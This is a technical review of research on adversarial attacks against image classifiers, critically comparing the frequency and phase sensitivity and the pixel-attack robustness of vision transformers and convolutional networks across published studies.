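Some attacks alter an image's frequency content without treating magnitude and phase separately. In *AdvDrop*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether a classifier fails when an image only loses a little information. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), AdvDrop works within JPEG compression and learns the quantisation table, the list of step sizes JPEG uses to round its DCT coefficients. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 and one of 4 becomes 0. Larger steps discard more information, and the attack searches for a table that makes the classifier fail.

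The attacked images have less detail and smaller file sizes, and they resist denoising defences better than ordinary adversarial examples do. This is plausible because a denoiser removes noise and can't easily restore missing detail. But the attack can only use the image's existing content, so it can hardly raise the model's confidence in the wrong label.

AdvDrop is not well suited to finding specifically low-frequency weaknesses. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the slowest pattern that varies within a block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, or 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. All slower variation is in the average brightness of the blocks, which has a single entry in the quantization table, so the attack can't treat 2 cycles per image differently from 10. Kim and colleagues describe AdvDrop as an attack on CNNs, and it provides no comparison with ViTs.

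*Crafting Adversarial Perturbations via Transformed Image Component Swapping* (2022) uses wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine components while preserving where each detail lies. The simplest wavelet turns the row (10, 12, 10, 12) into the averages of each pair of neighbouring pixels, 11 and 11, and half their differences, −1 and −1. Replacing the differences with +1 and +1 from another row gives (12, 10, 12, 10). One such step splits a whole image into four components: a coarse image and its horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. The attack replaces one of these components with the corresponding component of another image.

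Swapping alone requires no knowledge of the classifier. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable for comparing CNNs with ViTs, because the change isn't adapted to either model. Their objection doesn't apply to the full attack, which also uses PGD to add a perturbation to the altered component. The full attack reached success rates of up to 88.5% on ImageNet, compared with 53.8% for the best earlier attack. The experiments covered a range of networks, but the abstract and keywords mention only CNNs and deep networks in general, and the results aren't evidence about ViTs specifically. The bands are also very broad. In a 224-pixel image, the coarse component covers roughly everything up to 56 cycles in each direction, far more than the low bands where other experiments found ViTs to be weak.

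### A limit built from overlapping waves

*Frame the adversary* is the most recent of these alternatives, and it does include transformers. To avoid the mismatch between a frequency-based gradient and a pixel limit, Kouni and colleagues build the limit from a Gabor frame, a set of waves inside a window that slides across the image. The waves overlap, and there are more of them than the image has pixels, so one perturbation can be written in many ways. The allowed perturbations are those with

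$$\delta^{T}M_D\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M_D=\Psi^{*}D\Psi.$$

The matrix $\Psi$ measures how much of each wave the perturbation contains, and $D$ gives less weight to waves that largely duplicate others. The set is an ellipsoid. The attack follows the steepest direction under this measure of distance, then projects the result back onto the ellipsoid.

Kouni and colleagues computed each attack on one model and tested it on others. They compared their own attack with AutoAttack and with F-PGD, a version of PGD that uses the Fourier transform. The perturbation limits for AutoAttack and F-PGD were 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The table gives each attack's average success rate, in per cent, on the other models. The defended models came from RobustBench.

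| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary models | ImageNet, defended models | CIFAR-100, ordinary models | CIFAR-100, defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| F-PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

The Gabor attack and AutoAttack were almost equally successful on the model for which the perturbation was computed. The gap between them appears only when the perturbation is applied to other models.

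It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the waves, because the attacks may have been allowed different amounts of distortion. Kouni and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ so that their ellipsoid had the same volume as the set of perturbations allowed by the L-infinity limit, but sets of equal volume can allow different amounts of distortion. An ellipse that reaches 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in the other has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but it lets an attacker move ten times as far. In an image with thousands of dimensions, the longest directions can be much longer than the average. Doubling the limits barely changed the Gabor attack's success on ordinary ImageNet models, from 74.5% to 75.4%, while AutoAttack's rose from 33.6% to 44.0%. The Gabor attack may already have been allowed more distortion than it could use. Kouni and colleagues report that their attack does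 well on structural similarity for example images, but they do not compare success rates at equal PSNR.

In the printed settings, the frame shifts its waves in frequency by steps of 112 on a 224-pixel image, which leaves only zero and the fastest pixel-to-pixel alternation as frequencies in each direction. The window is as wide as the image. If the code follows these settings, the frame barely responds to patterns at frequencies between those two, so the limit is loosest for them. The attack might then succeed because of large perturbations at middle frequencies. Measuring the frequency content and PSNR of the finished perturbations would show whether it does.

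The models ranged from CNNs to transformers, but the averages pool all pairs of models, so they do not give separate success rates for ViTs.

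## Why vision transformers are sensitive to phase

At equal PSNR, Kim and colleagues' phase attack damaged plain ViTs more than their pixel attack did, while the pixel attack was stronger on ResNets. This is probably partly because the phase attack tends to change low frequencies. Kim and colleagues also propose that ViTs take more of their information from phase than CNNs do, that a phase change pushes a ViT's internal features along a straighter line, and that it disturbs attention more. They support each of these with an experiment.

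### Recombining two pictures

In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the Fourier magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another and found that people recognise the picture that supplied the phases. Rows of four pixels can show the same effect. The row (10, 12, 10, 12) has the Fourier terms 44 at frequency zero and −4 at the highest frequency, and the row (20, 16, 20, 16) has 72 and +8. Combining the first row's magnitudes with the second row's phases, which here are their signs, gives 44 and +4, the terms of the row (12, 10, 12, 10). This row has the brightness and contrast of the first row, but its brighter pixels are in the same positions as the second row's.

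Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, tried this on CNNs and got the opposite result. They combined the phases of a revolver image with the magnitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. A person still sees a revolver, but the CNN classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. They found the same effect with pairs of CIFAR-10 images and concluded that ordinarily trained CNNs attend more to magnitude than to phase. However, these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the effect occurs. They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of several mixtures of magnitudes and phases, which shows what a network can learn from such images but not what an ordinarily trained one uses.

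Kim and colleagues counted the outcomes over all possible pairs of their test images:

| Model | Class of the phase picture | Class of the magnitude picture | Some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

ResNet50 did no better at recognising the magnitude picture's class than chance, which is about 0.1% with 1,000 categories, so the revolver example doesn't generalise to this CNN. A jigsaw puzzle may be a special case because its regular texture covers the whole picture, and magnitudes preserve a good deal of information about such textures.

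Both models favoured the phase picture, but it has an advantage before any model is involved. Let picture $A$ supply the magnitudes and picture $B$ the phases. By Parseval's theorem, the pixel correlation between the recombined picture and $B$, leaving out the average brightness, is

$$\frac{\sum|F_A||F_B|}{\sqrt{\sum|F_A|^2\,\sum|F_B|^2}}.$$

Every term in the top sum is positive. In the corresponding sum for $A$, each term is $|F_A|^2\cos(\phi_A-\phi_B)$, and the terms largely cancel if the phases of the two pictures are unrelated. Most photographs have similar magnitudes, strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones, so the recombined picture resembles $B$ pixel by pixel and hardly resembles $A$. Any reasonable classifier should therefore label it $B$.

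The foreign magnitudes seem to explain why ResNet50 scored only 2.04% while ViT-B scored 33.92%. ResNet50 nearly always named a class that belonged to neither picture, as if it could not recognize the image at all. The result shows that ViT-B tolerates wrong magnitudes, but it does not show that ViT-B is sensitive to small changes of phase. Recombination replaces the entire magnitude spectrum, whereas an attack at 45 dB changes the picture by little more than one grey level on average.

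The two models also differ in training. Only ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and Kim and colleagues report no recombination result for their ViT-B trained on ordinary ImageNet alone. This difference could matter a great deal, because convolutional networks can evidently learn to use phase. According to *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), a ResNet-50 trained on images with every magnitude set to 1, which are barely recognisable to people, still learns features that help it classify ordinary photographs.

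### Phase inside the network

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) applies the swap to hidden layers instead of pixels. Yıldırım ran two images of different classes through a network, stopped at a chosen layer, and mixed their hidden states. The simplest version takes the magnitude of each number from one image and the sign from the other. The network then finishes its computation from the mixture and predicts a class. Yıldırım tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both with public ImageNet-1k weights, and restricted their predictions to 100 classes.

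When the swap took place in the last block, 91% of the ViT's predictions and 88% of the ResNet's followed the image that supplied the signs. For the ResNet, the swap had to come just before the block's final ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so leaves no negative signs to exchange. Yıldırım concludes that the two architectures share a code based on phase or sign and differ mainly in where it becomes visible.

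This result is less informative about image phase than it sounds, because the sign of a value in the hidden state is not the phase of a wave in the image. Like the pixel swap, the sign swap also has a built-in bias. If the two hidden states were unrelated lists of normally distributed numbers, the mixture would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 (2/π) with the list that supplied the signs and about zero with the other. Yıldırım acknowledges that the swap itself inflates this similarity and therefore relies on the predictions, but a classifier that responds to the direction of its features would tend to follow the signs anyway.

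Yıldırım also ran a more directly relevant test, which takes the Fourier transform of each feature map across its spatial grid and swaps the phases between images. Near the second block of ResNet-50, the prediction matched the image that supplied the phase about 70% of the time. When Kim and colleagues swapped phases in the pixels, predictions from the same model family matched it in only 2.04% of cases. Yıldırım's task was easier because it had 100 possible answers instead of 1,000, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. ResNets seem to use spatial phase once their early layers have extracted features. They may do poorly on recombined photographs because those early layers receive textures with the wrong strengths.

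### Shrinking magnitudes and phases

Kim and colleagues also reduced the magnitudes or the phases of unattacked images by a fraction $r$:

$$M'=(1-r)M\qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi'=(1-r)\phi.$$

Both ResNet50 and ViT-B lost more accuracy when the phases shrank than when the magnitudes did. With magnitudes cut by 90%, ViT-B still classified 85.6% of the images correctly. Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that the phase attack is stronger because corrupting phase harms the models more than corrupting magnitude does.

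But the inverse Fourier transform is linear, so multiplying every magnitude by the same factor multiplies every pixel by that factor:

$$\mathcal F^{-1}\{0.1\,M e^{j\phi}\}=0.1\,\mathcal F^{-1}\{M e^{j\phi}\}=0.1\,X.$$

The row (10, 12, 10, 12) becomes (1, 1.2, 1, 1.2), which makes the picture ten times darker and changes nothing else. The information in a magnitude spectrum lies in the relative strengths of the waves, which the test preserves. The 85.6% result therefore shows that ViT-B handles dark pictures well, but it is almost no evidence about whether ViT-B uses the magnitude spectrum.

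Shrinking the phases changes a picture far more than shrinking the magnitudes. At $r=1$ every phase is zero, so all the waves peak together in one corner and the objects disappear. Even a 10% reduction produces a root-mean-square error of about 18% of the picture's contrast if the phases are spread evenly between −π and π, compared with 10% for the same reduction in magnitudes.

Some phase changes are also harmless. Shifting an image sideways by 8 pixels, with wraparound at the edges, leaves every magnitude unchanged. In an image 224 pixels wide, it changes the phase of a wave with 14 horizontal cycles by π, the largest possible amount, yet it would barely affect most classifiers' predictions. Comparing this shift with random changes to the magnitudes could therefore make magnitude seem more important than phase even if it isn't. A fair test would change the relative strengths of the waves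 in one condition and their relative positions in the other, at equal PSNR.

Even a fair test would not settle the main question if both models showed the same result. ResNet50 was also more sensitive to the phase reduction, although the pixel attack affected it most.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained adversarial examples by the near-linearity of networks, which lets many small changes in the right direction add up. Building on this, Kim and colleagues reason that a perturbation moves a network's features steadily in the intended direction if the network responds linearly, but that otherwise the features deviate and the attack weakens. They argue that transformers are nonlinear enough to resist the pixel attack, which adds its perturbation linearly, but not the phase attack, which changes the image nonlinearly.

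To measure this, they moved along a straight line from the clean image $X$ to the attacked image $X'$:

$$X_\epsilon=X+\epsilon(X'-X),\qquad 0\le\epsilon\le1.$$

Let $g(X_\epsilon)$ be the features in the layer before the classification head. At each point they took a small step $\Delta\epsilon$ backwards and another forwards. Call the resulting changes in the features $d_-$ and $d_+$. The measure is then

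$$\theta_\epsilon=\pi-\arccos\left(\frac{d_-\cdot d_+}{\|d_-\|\,\|d_+\|}\right).$$

The angle $\theta_\epsilon$ measures how sharply the feature path turns. If the path is straight, $g(X_\epsilon)=a+\epsilon b$ for some fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. The forward change $\Delta\epsilon\,b$ and the backward change $-\Delta\epsilon\,b$ then point in opposite directions, so the fraction is −1, the arccosine is π, and $\theta_\epsilon=0$. A right-angled turn gives π/2 and a complete reversal gives π.

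With $\lambda=5\times10^3$ and $\Delta\epsilon=0.001$, the angles for ViT-B and Swin-B stayed small along the path to a phase-attacked image but had high peaks along the path to a pixel-attacked image. The feature paths evidently differ, but there are several reasons to doubt that the nonlinearity of a phase change is the cause.

The most basic one is that both paths are straight lines in pixel space. The images between $X$ and $X'$ are blends of the two, not images with partly shifted phases. For a wave $a\cos s$ shifted by $\delta$, the halfway blend is

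$$\tfrac12\big[a\cos s+a\cos(s+\delta)\big]=a\cos\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\cos\big(s+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big),$$

whereas half the phase shift would give $a\cos(s+\delta/2)$. For a shift of 0.1 radians, the blend is only about 0.1% weaker, so the phase change is nearly linear in the pixels anyway. For a shift of π, the blended wave vanishes halfway, while the phase-shifted wave keeps its full strength and slides across. The experiment measures the blend in both cases, and so never tests the nonlinear path to which Kim and colleagues attribute the effect.

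And because the classifier receives only the finished image, a nonlinear parametrisation can only help by leading the optimiser to a better $X'$.

Kim and colleagues also found transformers more vulnerable than ResNets to the magnitude attack, at distortions where success rates were fairly high. This conflicts with the explanation that linear perturbations fail on transformers because they are linear. The magnitude attack is linear in its variables until the final clipping, because the inverse transform of the rescaled waves is a weighted sum of those waves. Kim and colleagues do not report $\theta_\epsilon$ for this attack.

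The sizes of the perturbations were also uncontrolled. Longer steps along a smoothly curved path give larger angles. On a circle of radius $R$, for example, a step of length $s$ turns the direction by $s/R$. The two attacks used the same $\lambda$, but that doesn't guarantee equal distortion, and $\Delta\epsilon$ is a fraction of the distortion each attack produced.

### Curved feature paths

The angle measure comes from *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022), by an overlapping group, Kim, Park and colleagues. They wanted to explain two findings that seemed to conflict. Transformers on ImageNet were less confident than their accuracy justified, which suggests that images lie close to a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. But an attacker had to move an image further along the FGSM direction to change the predicted label in a transformer than in a CNN.

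They divided a straight path in the FGSM direction into 50 steps and measured how much the features changed direction at each step. In ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, both CNNs, the features turned little. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, they turned sharply in the first few steps and then moved almost straight. In transformers, the images with the sharpest initial turns were also the most robust to a ten-step version of FGSM, though the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002, about a quarter or half of a grey level.

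Kim, Park and colleagues then added random noise before computing the FGSM direction. From the noisy image, the feature path was much straighter and the boundary was closer. They infer that a boundary was already nearby, but the curved region kept the attack from finding it. If so, the transformers resist pixel attacks partly because the attacks fail to find nearby boundaries, which is consistent with C&W's strong results on the same models.

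However, the noise was not small. Its root-mean-square size was 0.05 for Swin-T and 0.20 for ViT-B/16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which by itself gives a PSNR of about 26 dB and 14 dB respectively. A short path from such a noisy image to the boundary doesn't establish that the path from the clean image is short.

The study also tested 1,000 directions for each of ten images and found sharp turns on average in the two transformers. But these were all FGSM directions, each computed for a different target category. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount, up or down, so it can't produce smooth gradients of shading. The study therefore doesn't show whether transformers are also curved in the low-frequency directions that the phase attack tends to use. If they are nearly straight in those directions, the perturbation's frequencies alone could explain the small angles that Kim and colleagues measured.

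Self-attention is one source of the curvature. Its scores multiply one function of the tokens by another, so doubling all the tokens quadruples the scores, and softmax adds further nonlinearity. It isn't the only source, though. Kim, Park and colleagues measured how much each type of component added to the first turn:

| Component | ResNet50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
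| Self-attention | – | 0.224π | – |
| Layer normalisation | – | 0.125π | 0.111π |
| Activation function | 0.105π (ReLU) | 0.241π (GELU) | 0.236π (GELU) |

ConvNeXt, a CNN that uses layer normalisation and GELU, behaved like the transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each token to a standard mean and spread, and GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. DeiT-Ti became less curved and less robust when it was trained with a CNN teacher.

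The DeiT result is the best evidence for some version of the linearity argument. In the phase-attack experiments, the pixel attack was the strongest on DeiT-S with a CNN teacher, while DeiT-S without a teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack. If distillation makes DeiT-S more linear, as it did the smaller DeiT-Ti, then the pixel attack was more effective relative to the phase attack on the more linear model. The argument would then be about the curvature of particular models rather than transformers as a class, and it would predict that the phase attack also beats the pixel attack on ConvNeXt.

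### Curvature along natural videos

Kim, Park and colleagues found that curvature was associated with robustness, but other work seems to point the other way. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training makes feature paths straighter, and that among ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10, greater straightening was associated with higher accuracy under attack.

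The two groups use essentially the same angle but follow different paths. Harrington and colleagues take successive frames of a video, let $x_t$ be the network's features for frame $t$, and compute

$$v_t=x_t-x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

The measure is the average of $c_t$ over the video minus the same average for the raw pixels, because a natural video is already strongly curved in pixel space. The video's path follows changes such as rippling water or a person walking through a crowd, in large steps that were not chosen to fool a classifier. In the linearity tests, by contrast, the path in pixel space is straight, the steps are tiny, and an attack determines their direction.

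The results don't contradict each other, because a network could be straight on one kind of path and curved on the other. They may also concern different kinds of robustness. Adversarial training reduces the harm that perturbations can do, whereas curvature around an image in an ordinary transformer may only make harmful perturbations harder to find.

In both a standard ViT-B/16 and a standard ResNet50, the representations of the videos were more curved than the pixel input. This curvature therefore doesn't distinguish transformers from CNNs, and since the videos involve no spectral attacks, it can't explain sensitivity to phase.

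### Changes in attention

Finally, Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between DeiT-S's attention maps before and after each attack. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map had changed at most in its overall level and contrast. They computed the maps with rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each part of the picture contributes to the output. The attacked images had an average PSNR of about 50 dB.

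| Attack | Average correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.873 |
| Phase | 0.886 |
| Pixel | 0.918 |

Kim and colleagues write that the phase attack changed attention more than the magnitude and pixel attacks did, and suggest that this makes it more effective. But in their own results, the magnitude attack has the lowest correlation, so it changed the attention maps most. They repeat both the numbers and the statement in the published supplement.

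Even with the sentence corrected, the evidence doesn't support the explanation. On DeiT-S, the pixel attack was the most effective of the three, yet it changed attention least. DeiT-S is also a poor choice of model, since Kim and colleagues themselves say it behaves more like a ResNet than the other transformers do. And rollout leaves out the value vectors that attention averages, so an attack could change what the tokens contain, and therefore the label, while barely changing the map.

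### Telling phase apart from frequency

Neither the reduction test nor the attention maps support the claim that ViTs have a special weakness to phase. Recombination shows a real difference between two particular models, but that difference may come from their training. The linearity argument remains plausible in a narrower form, in which curved feature paths may mislead a pixel attack's search, while the phase attack searches in directions where the features respond more steadily. A simpler possible explanation is that ViTs are weak at low and intermediate frequencies, which the phase attack happens to favour.

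A short expansion shows how to separate phase from frequency. If an attacker changes a magnitude by a small fraction $m$ and a phase by a small angle $\delta$, the Fourier term becomes

$$M(1+m)\,e^{j(\phi+\delta)}\approx Me^{j\phi}\,(1+m+j\delta).$$

The phase and magnitude attacks both change each Fourier coefficient in proportion to its magnitude $M$, so both change strong, low-frequency waves the most. The two changes differ only in direction, at right angles in the complex plane. The phase attack was usually stronger at equal PSNR, which suggests that phase matters apart from which frequencies are changed. But this was true of both CNNs and transformers, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

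The missing comparison is a pixel attack with the same preference for strong waves. Its perturbation would be

$$\delta_{\text{pixel}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\{M\otimes z\},$$

where the attacker is free to choose the complex numbers $z$, as long as paired terms match so that the pixels stay real. This attack is linear and can change magnitude and phase alike. An experimenter would run it alongside the phase attack and the ordinary pixel attack on a ViT and a ResNet trained on the same images with the same augmentation, tune the learning rate separately for each attack, and compare them at equal PSNR.

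If the weighted pixel attack did as well as the phase attack on the ViT, the apparent sensitivity to phase could be explained by sensitivity to the frequencies where photographs have the most energy, or by the ordinary pixel attack searching badly. If the phase attack still did better, and only on the ViT, the evidence for sensitivity to phase would be much stronger. Adding ConvNeXt to the comparison would show whether the effect is associated with self-attention or with the curvature that ConvNeXt shares with transformers.

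## How attack strength and training change the comparison with convolutional networks

Much of the disagreement over whether ViTs resist pixel attacks better than CNNs comes from differences in attack strength and in which trained models researchers tested. These choices also affect the frequency results, because most of those results come from the same kind of publicly available models.

### The two camps

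Shao and colleagues attacked 20 public models using AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 0.001, for pixel values between 0 and 1. ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy, and no CNN kept more than 21.6%. Benz and colleagues used PGD with a limit of 0.3 grey levels, which fooled ViT-B/16 on 63.6% of images and ResNet-50 on 86.3%. Their ViTs were more accurate under attack than each CNN in over 945 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. An attack that uses only the predicted label also had to change images more to fool ViT-B/16, by an average L2 distance of 4.0, compared with 1.7 for ResNet-50. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges, 2021) also concluded that ViTs resist pixel attacks better than CNNs.

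Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked seven ImageNet models with a perturbation limit of 0.062. PGD, C&W and the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack each reduced the accuracy of all seven to 0%, and they concluded that ViTs offer no extra security. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large ViTs with small CNNs that were trained differently. They adversarially trained a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size and found them equally robust.

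Kim and colleagues place a third study in this camp, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021). But the paper itself is more favourable to ViTs. It concludes that they are at least as robust as ResNets when pre-trained on enough data, and reports that they did better under PGD even when trained only on ordinary ImageNet.

### Attack strength

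The studies used very different limits. Each limit sets a lowest possible PSNR, which an attack reaches if it moves every pixel by the full amount, and this puts the results on one scale:

| Study | ViT and CNN | Attack | Limit in grey levels | Lowest possible PSNR | ViT accuracy | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S/16, ResNet50-32x4d | AutoAttack | 0.26 | 60 dB | 48.1% | 13.2% |
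| Bai, Mei and colleagues | DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 0.26 | 60 dB | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | PGD | 0.3 | 59 dB | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | PGD | 1 | 48 dB | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Bai, Mei and colleagues | DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 4 | 36 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | PGD | 15.8 | 24 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% |

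None of these models had adversarial training. The ViTs are more accurate under attack at the smaller limits, and from about one grey level upwards every model's accuracy is close to zero. Mahmood and colleagues are right that an undefended ViT is insecure, but models that all score zero can't be ranked. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used a limit of one grey level, on images that they mostly resized to 384 by 384 pixels.

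The ViT advantage is small when measured by how far the attacker must change the pixels. Benz and colleagues found that PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of images at 0.3 grey levels and ViT-B/16 on 86.5% at 0.5. For about the same success rate, the attacker needed 0.2 grey levels more against the ViT, an increase of about 4.4 dB. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so saving a picture rounds away any change smaller than half a level. The clearest ViT advantages therefore apply to attackers who can feed fractional pixel values to the model, or who alter a larger picture that the model then shrinks.

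Kim and colleagues found the same dependence on attack strength when they ran FGSM, PGD and C&W at several strengths and plotted attack success against PSNR. Under FGSM, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB but about equally vulnerable between 30 and 35 dB. Under PGD, all models failed almost every time at low PSNR and differed in robustness only above about 40 dB. C&W showed a similar pattern at higher PSNR.

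At the weakest setting tested by Benz and colleagues, PGD had a higher success rate on a ViT than on ResNet-50 because the ViT was less accurate on unattacked images. With a limit of 0.1 grey levels, the rates were 44.9% on a ViT-L/16 trained only on ordinary ImageNet and 35.8% on ResNet-50. At 0.3 grey levels, the order reversed, with rates of 77.0% and 86.3%. These rates count every misclassified image as a success, including the 20.8% that the ViT and the 7.0% that ResNet-50 got wrong before the attack. Assuming that those images stayed misclassified, PGD at the 0.1 limit flipped about 30% of the ViT's correct answers and 31% of ResNet-50's.

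### Attack quality

Since an attack can fail merely because it is poor, the accuracy $R_A$ measured under an attack $A$ can only overstate the true robust accuracy $R^*$:

$$R^*(\epsilon)\le R_A(\epsilon).$$

How much it overstates can differ from model to model, so two measured accuracies don't settle which model is really more robust. Shao and colleagues ran both 40-step PGD and AutoAttack at a limit of 0.001, and the difference is large for some models (accuracy in per cent):

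| Model | Type | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | plain ViT | 55.4 | 48.1 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | plain ViT | 48.9 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-S, no teacher | plain ViT | 48.9 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| Swin-S | windowed transformer | 40.0 | 7.9 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 42.4 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| VGG16 | CNN | 26.3 | 16.7 | 9.6 |

Under PGD, Swin-S looks clearly more robust than ResNet50-32x4d and VGG16. Under AutoAttack it is less robust than either. Anyone who had only the PGD column would have counted Swin as more evidence for transformers. The plain ViTs keep most of their accuracy, so their lead over these CNNs at this limit isn't simply a failure of PGD. (In the frequency experiment of the same study, the unfiltered PGD results printed for ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer match the AutoAttack figures, so they shouldn't be compared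 with the filtered ones.)

AutoAttack does better partly because it counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Four attacks that each miss 40% of images can together miss far fewer if they miss different ones.

Shao and colleagues ran PGD for more steps to check whether it had stopped too early on ViTs. The loss levelled off much lower for ViT-S/16 than for ResNet18, which they took as evidence that the optimisation was sufficient. A flat loss curve shows that more steps of the same attack won't help, but a different attack still might. The modest drop for ViT-S/16 under AutoAttack is better evidence that PGD was sufficient on that model.

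Weak attacks can also make CNNs look more robust than they are. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues on ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4, a very wide ResNet with large-scale pre-training, kept 60.9% accuracy under FGSM, more than twice the 23.1% of ViT-B/16. PGD reduced the accuracy of both models to zero.

Benz and colleagues measured the average L2 length of the perturbations found by C&W and by DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest estimated boundary. C&W is usually the stronger attack, but DeepFool found shorter perturbations on eight of the ten models, so their C&W was probably not well tuned. The shorter of the two averages is 0.425 for the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, 0.308 for the ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary ImageNet and 0.287 for ResNet-50. The ViT's lead over the ResNet is therefore 48% with ImageNet-21K pre-training, but only 7% when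 both models are trained on the same images.

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks. Shao and colleagues used denoised randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a learned denoiser and takes a vote over the predicted labels. A clear enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation within a certain L2 distance can change the vote. At a distance of 0.5, the guarantee covered 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet50.

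However, this guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together, and the ViT system was already much more accurate on noisy images. ViT-S/16 with its denoiser scored 64.8%, compared with 47.8% for ResNet50 with its own. Shao and colleagues report that denoisers for ResNets were harder to train. The certified accuracies are 61% of the starting score for the ViT system and 56% for the ResNet system. Most of the gap in certified accuracy therefore reflects how well each system handles random noise, which has most of its energy at high frequencies, where ViTs already have the advantage.

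### Public models and matched training

A public checkpoint (a file of trained weights) comes with a training set, an optimiser, a set of augmentations and a training length as well as an architecture. Four of the models that Shao and colleagues tested have essentially the same ViT-B/16 design. Under AutoAttack at 0.001 they scored:

| Model | Training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | ordinary ImageNet, strong augmentation | 20.4% |
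| ViT-B/16 | pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 39.8% |
| DeiT-B, distilled | as DeiT-B, with a CNN teacher | 42.7% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | ordinary ImageNet, sharpness-aware minimisation | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours parameters whose close neighbours also have a low loss. Changing only the training moved one architecture's accuracy by 39 points, more than the 27-point gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

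Matching the training shrinks the gap between architectures. Shao and colleagues tested the public DeiT-S and ResNet50-32x4d, which are almost equally accurate on clean images, and their results under attack differed by 17.0 points. Bai, Mei and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 passes each over ImageNet, reaching clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. Under the same attack at the same limit, the two models differed by 4.3 points. Their training still wasn't fully matched, because DeiT-S had a different optimiser and three strong augmentations that the ResNet lacked.

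They then trained both models adversarially, with single-step PGD and a limit of 4/255. At first DeiT-S was ahead, but changing one component of the ResNet removed the difference:

| Model | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

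Bai, Mei and colleagues attribute the gain to the smoothness of GELU and say that the sharp corner in ReLU weakens adversarial training. A ViT normally uses GELU and an older ResNet uses ReLU, so comparing the two standard models confuses an effect of the activation function with an effect of self-attention.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to compare the architectures fairly. With full augmentation from the start, adversarial training of DeiT-S collapsed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with DeiT's optimiser and became unstable with the strong augmentations. Shao and colleagues had defended using public checkpoints because a common recipe may suit one architecture better, so they preferred models that their designers had tuned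 separately. This is sensible for someone choosing a released model, but it doesn't help to isolate what self-attention contributes.

Adversarial training makes vision transformers and convolutional networks similarly robust. When Shao and colleagues adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, a ViT-B with 4-pixel patches reached 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and WideResNet-34-10, a large CNN, reached 48.4%. They trained for only 20 epochs, which may have lowered both scores.

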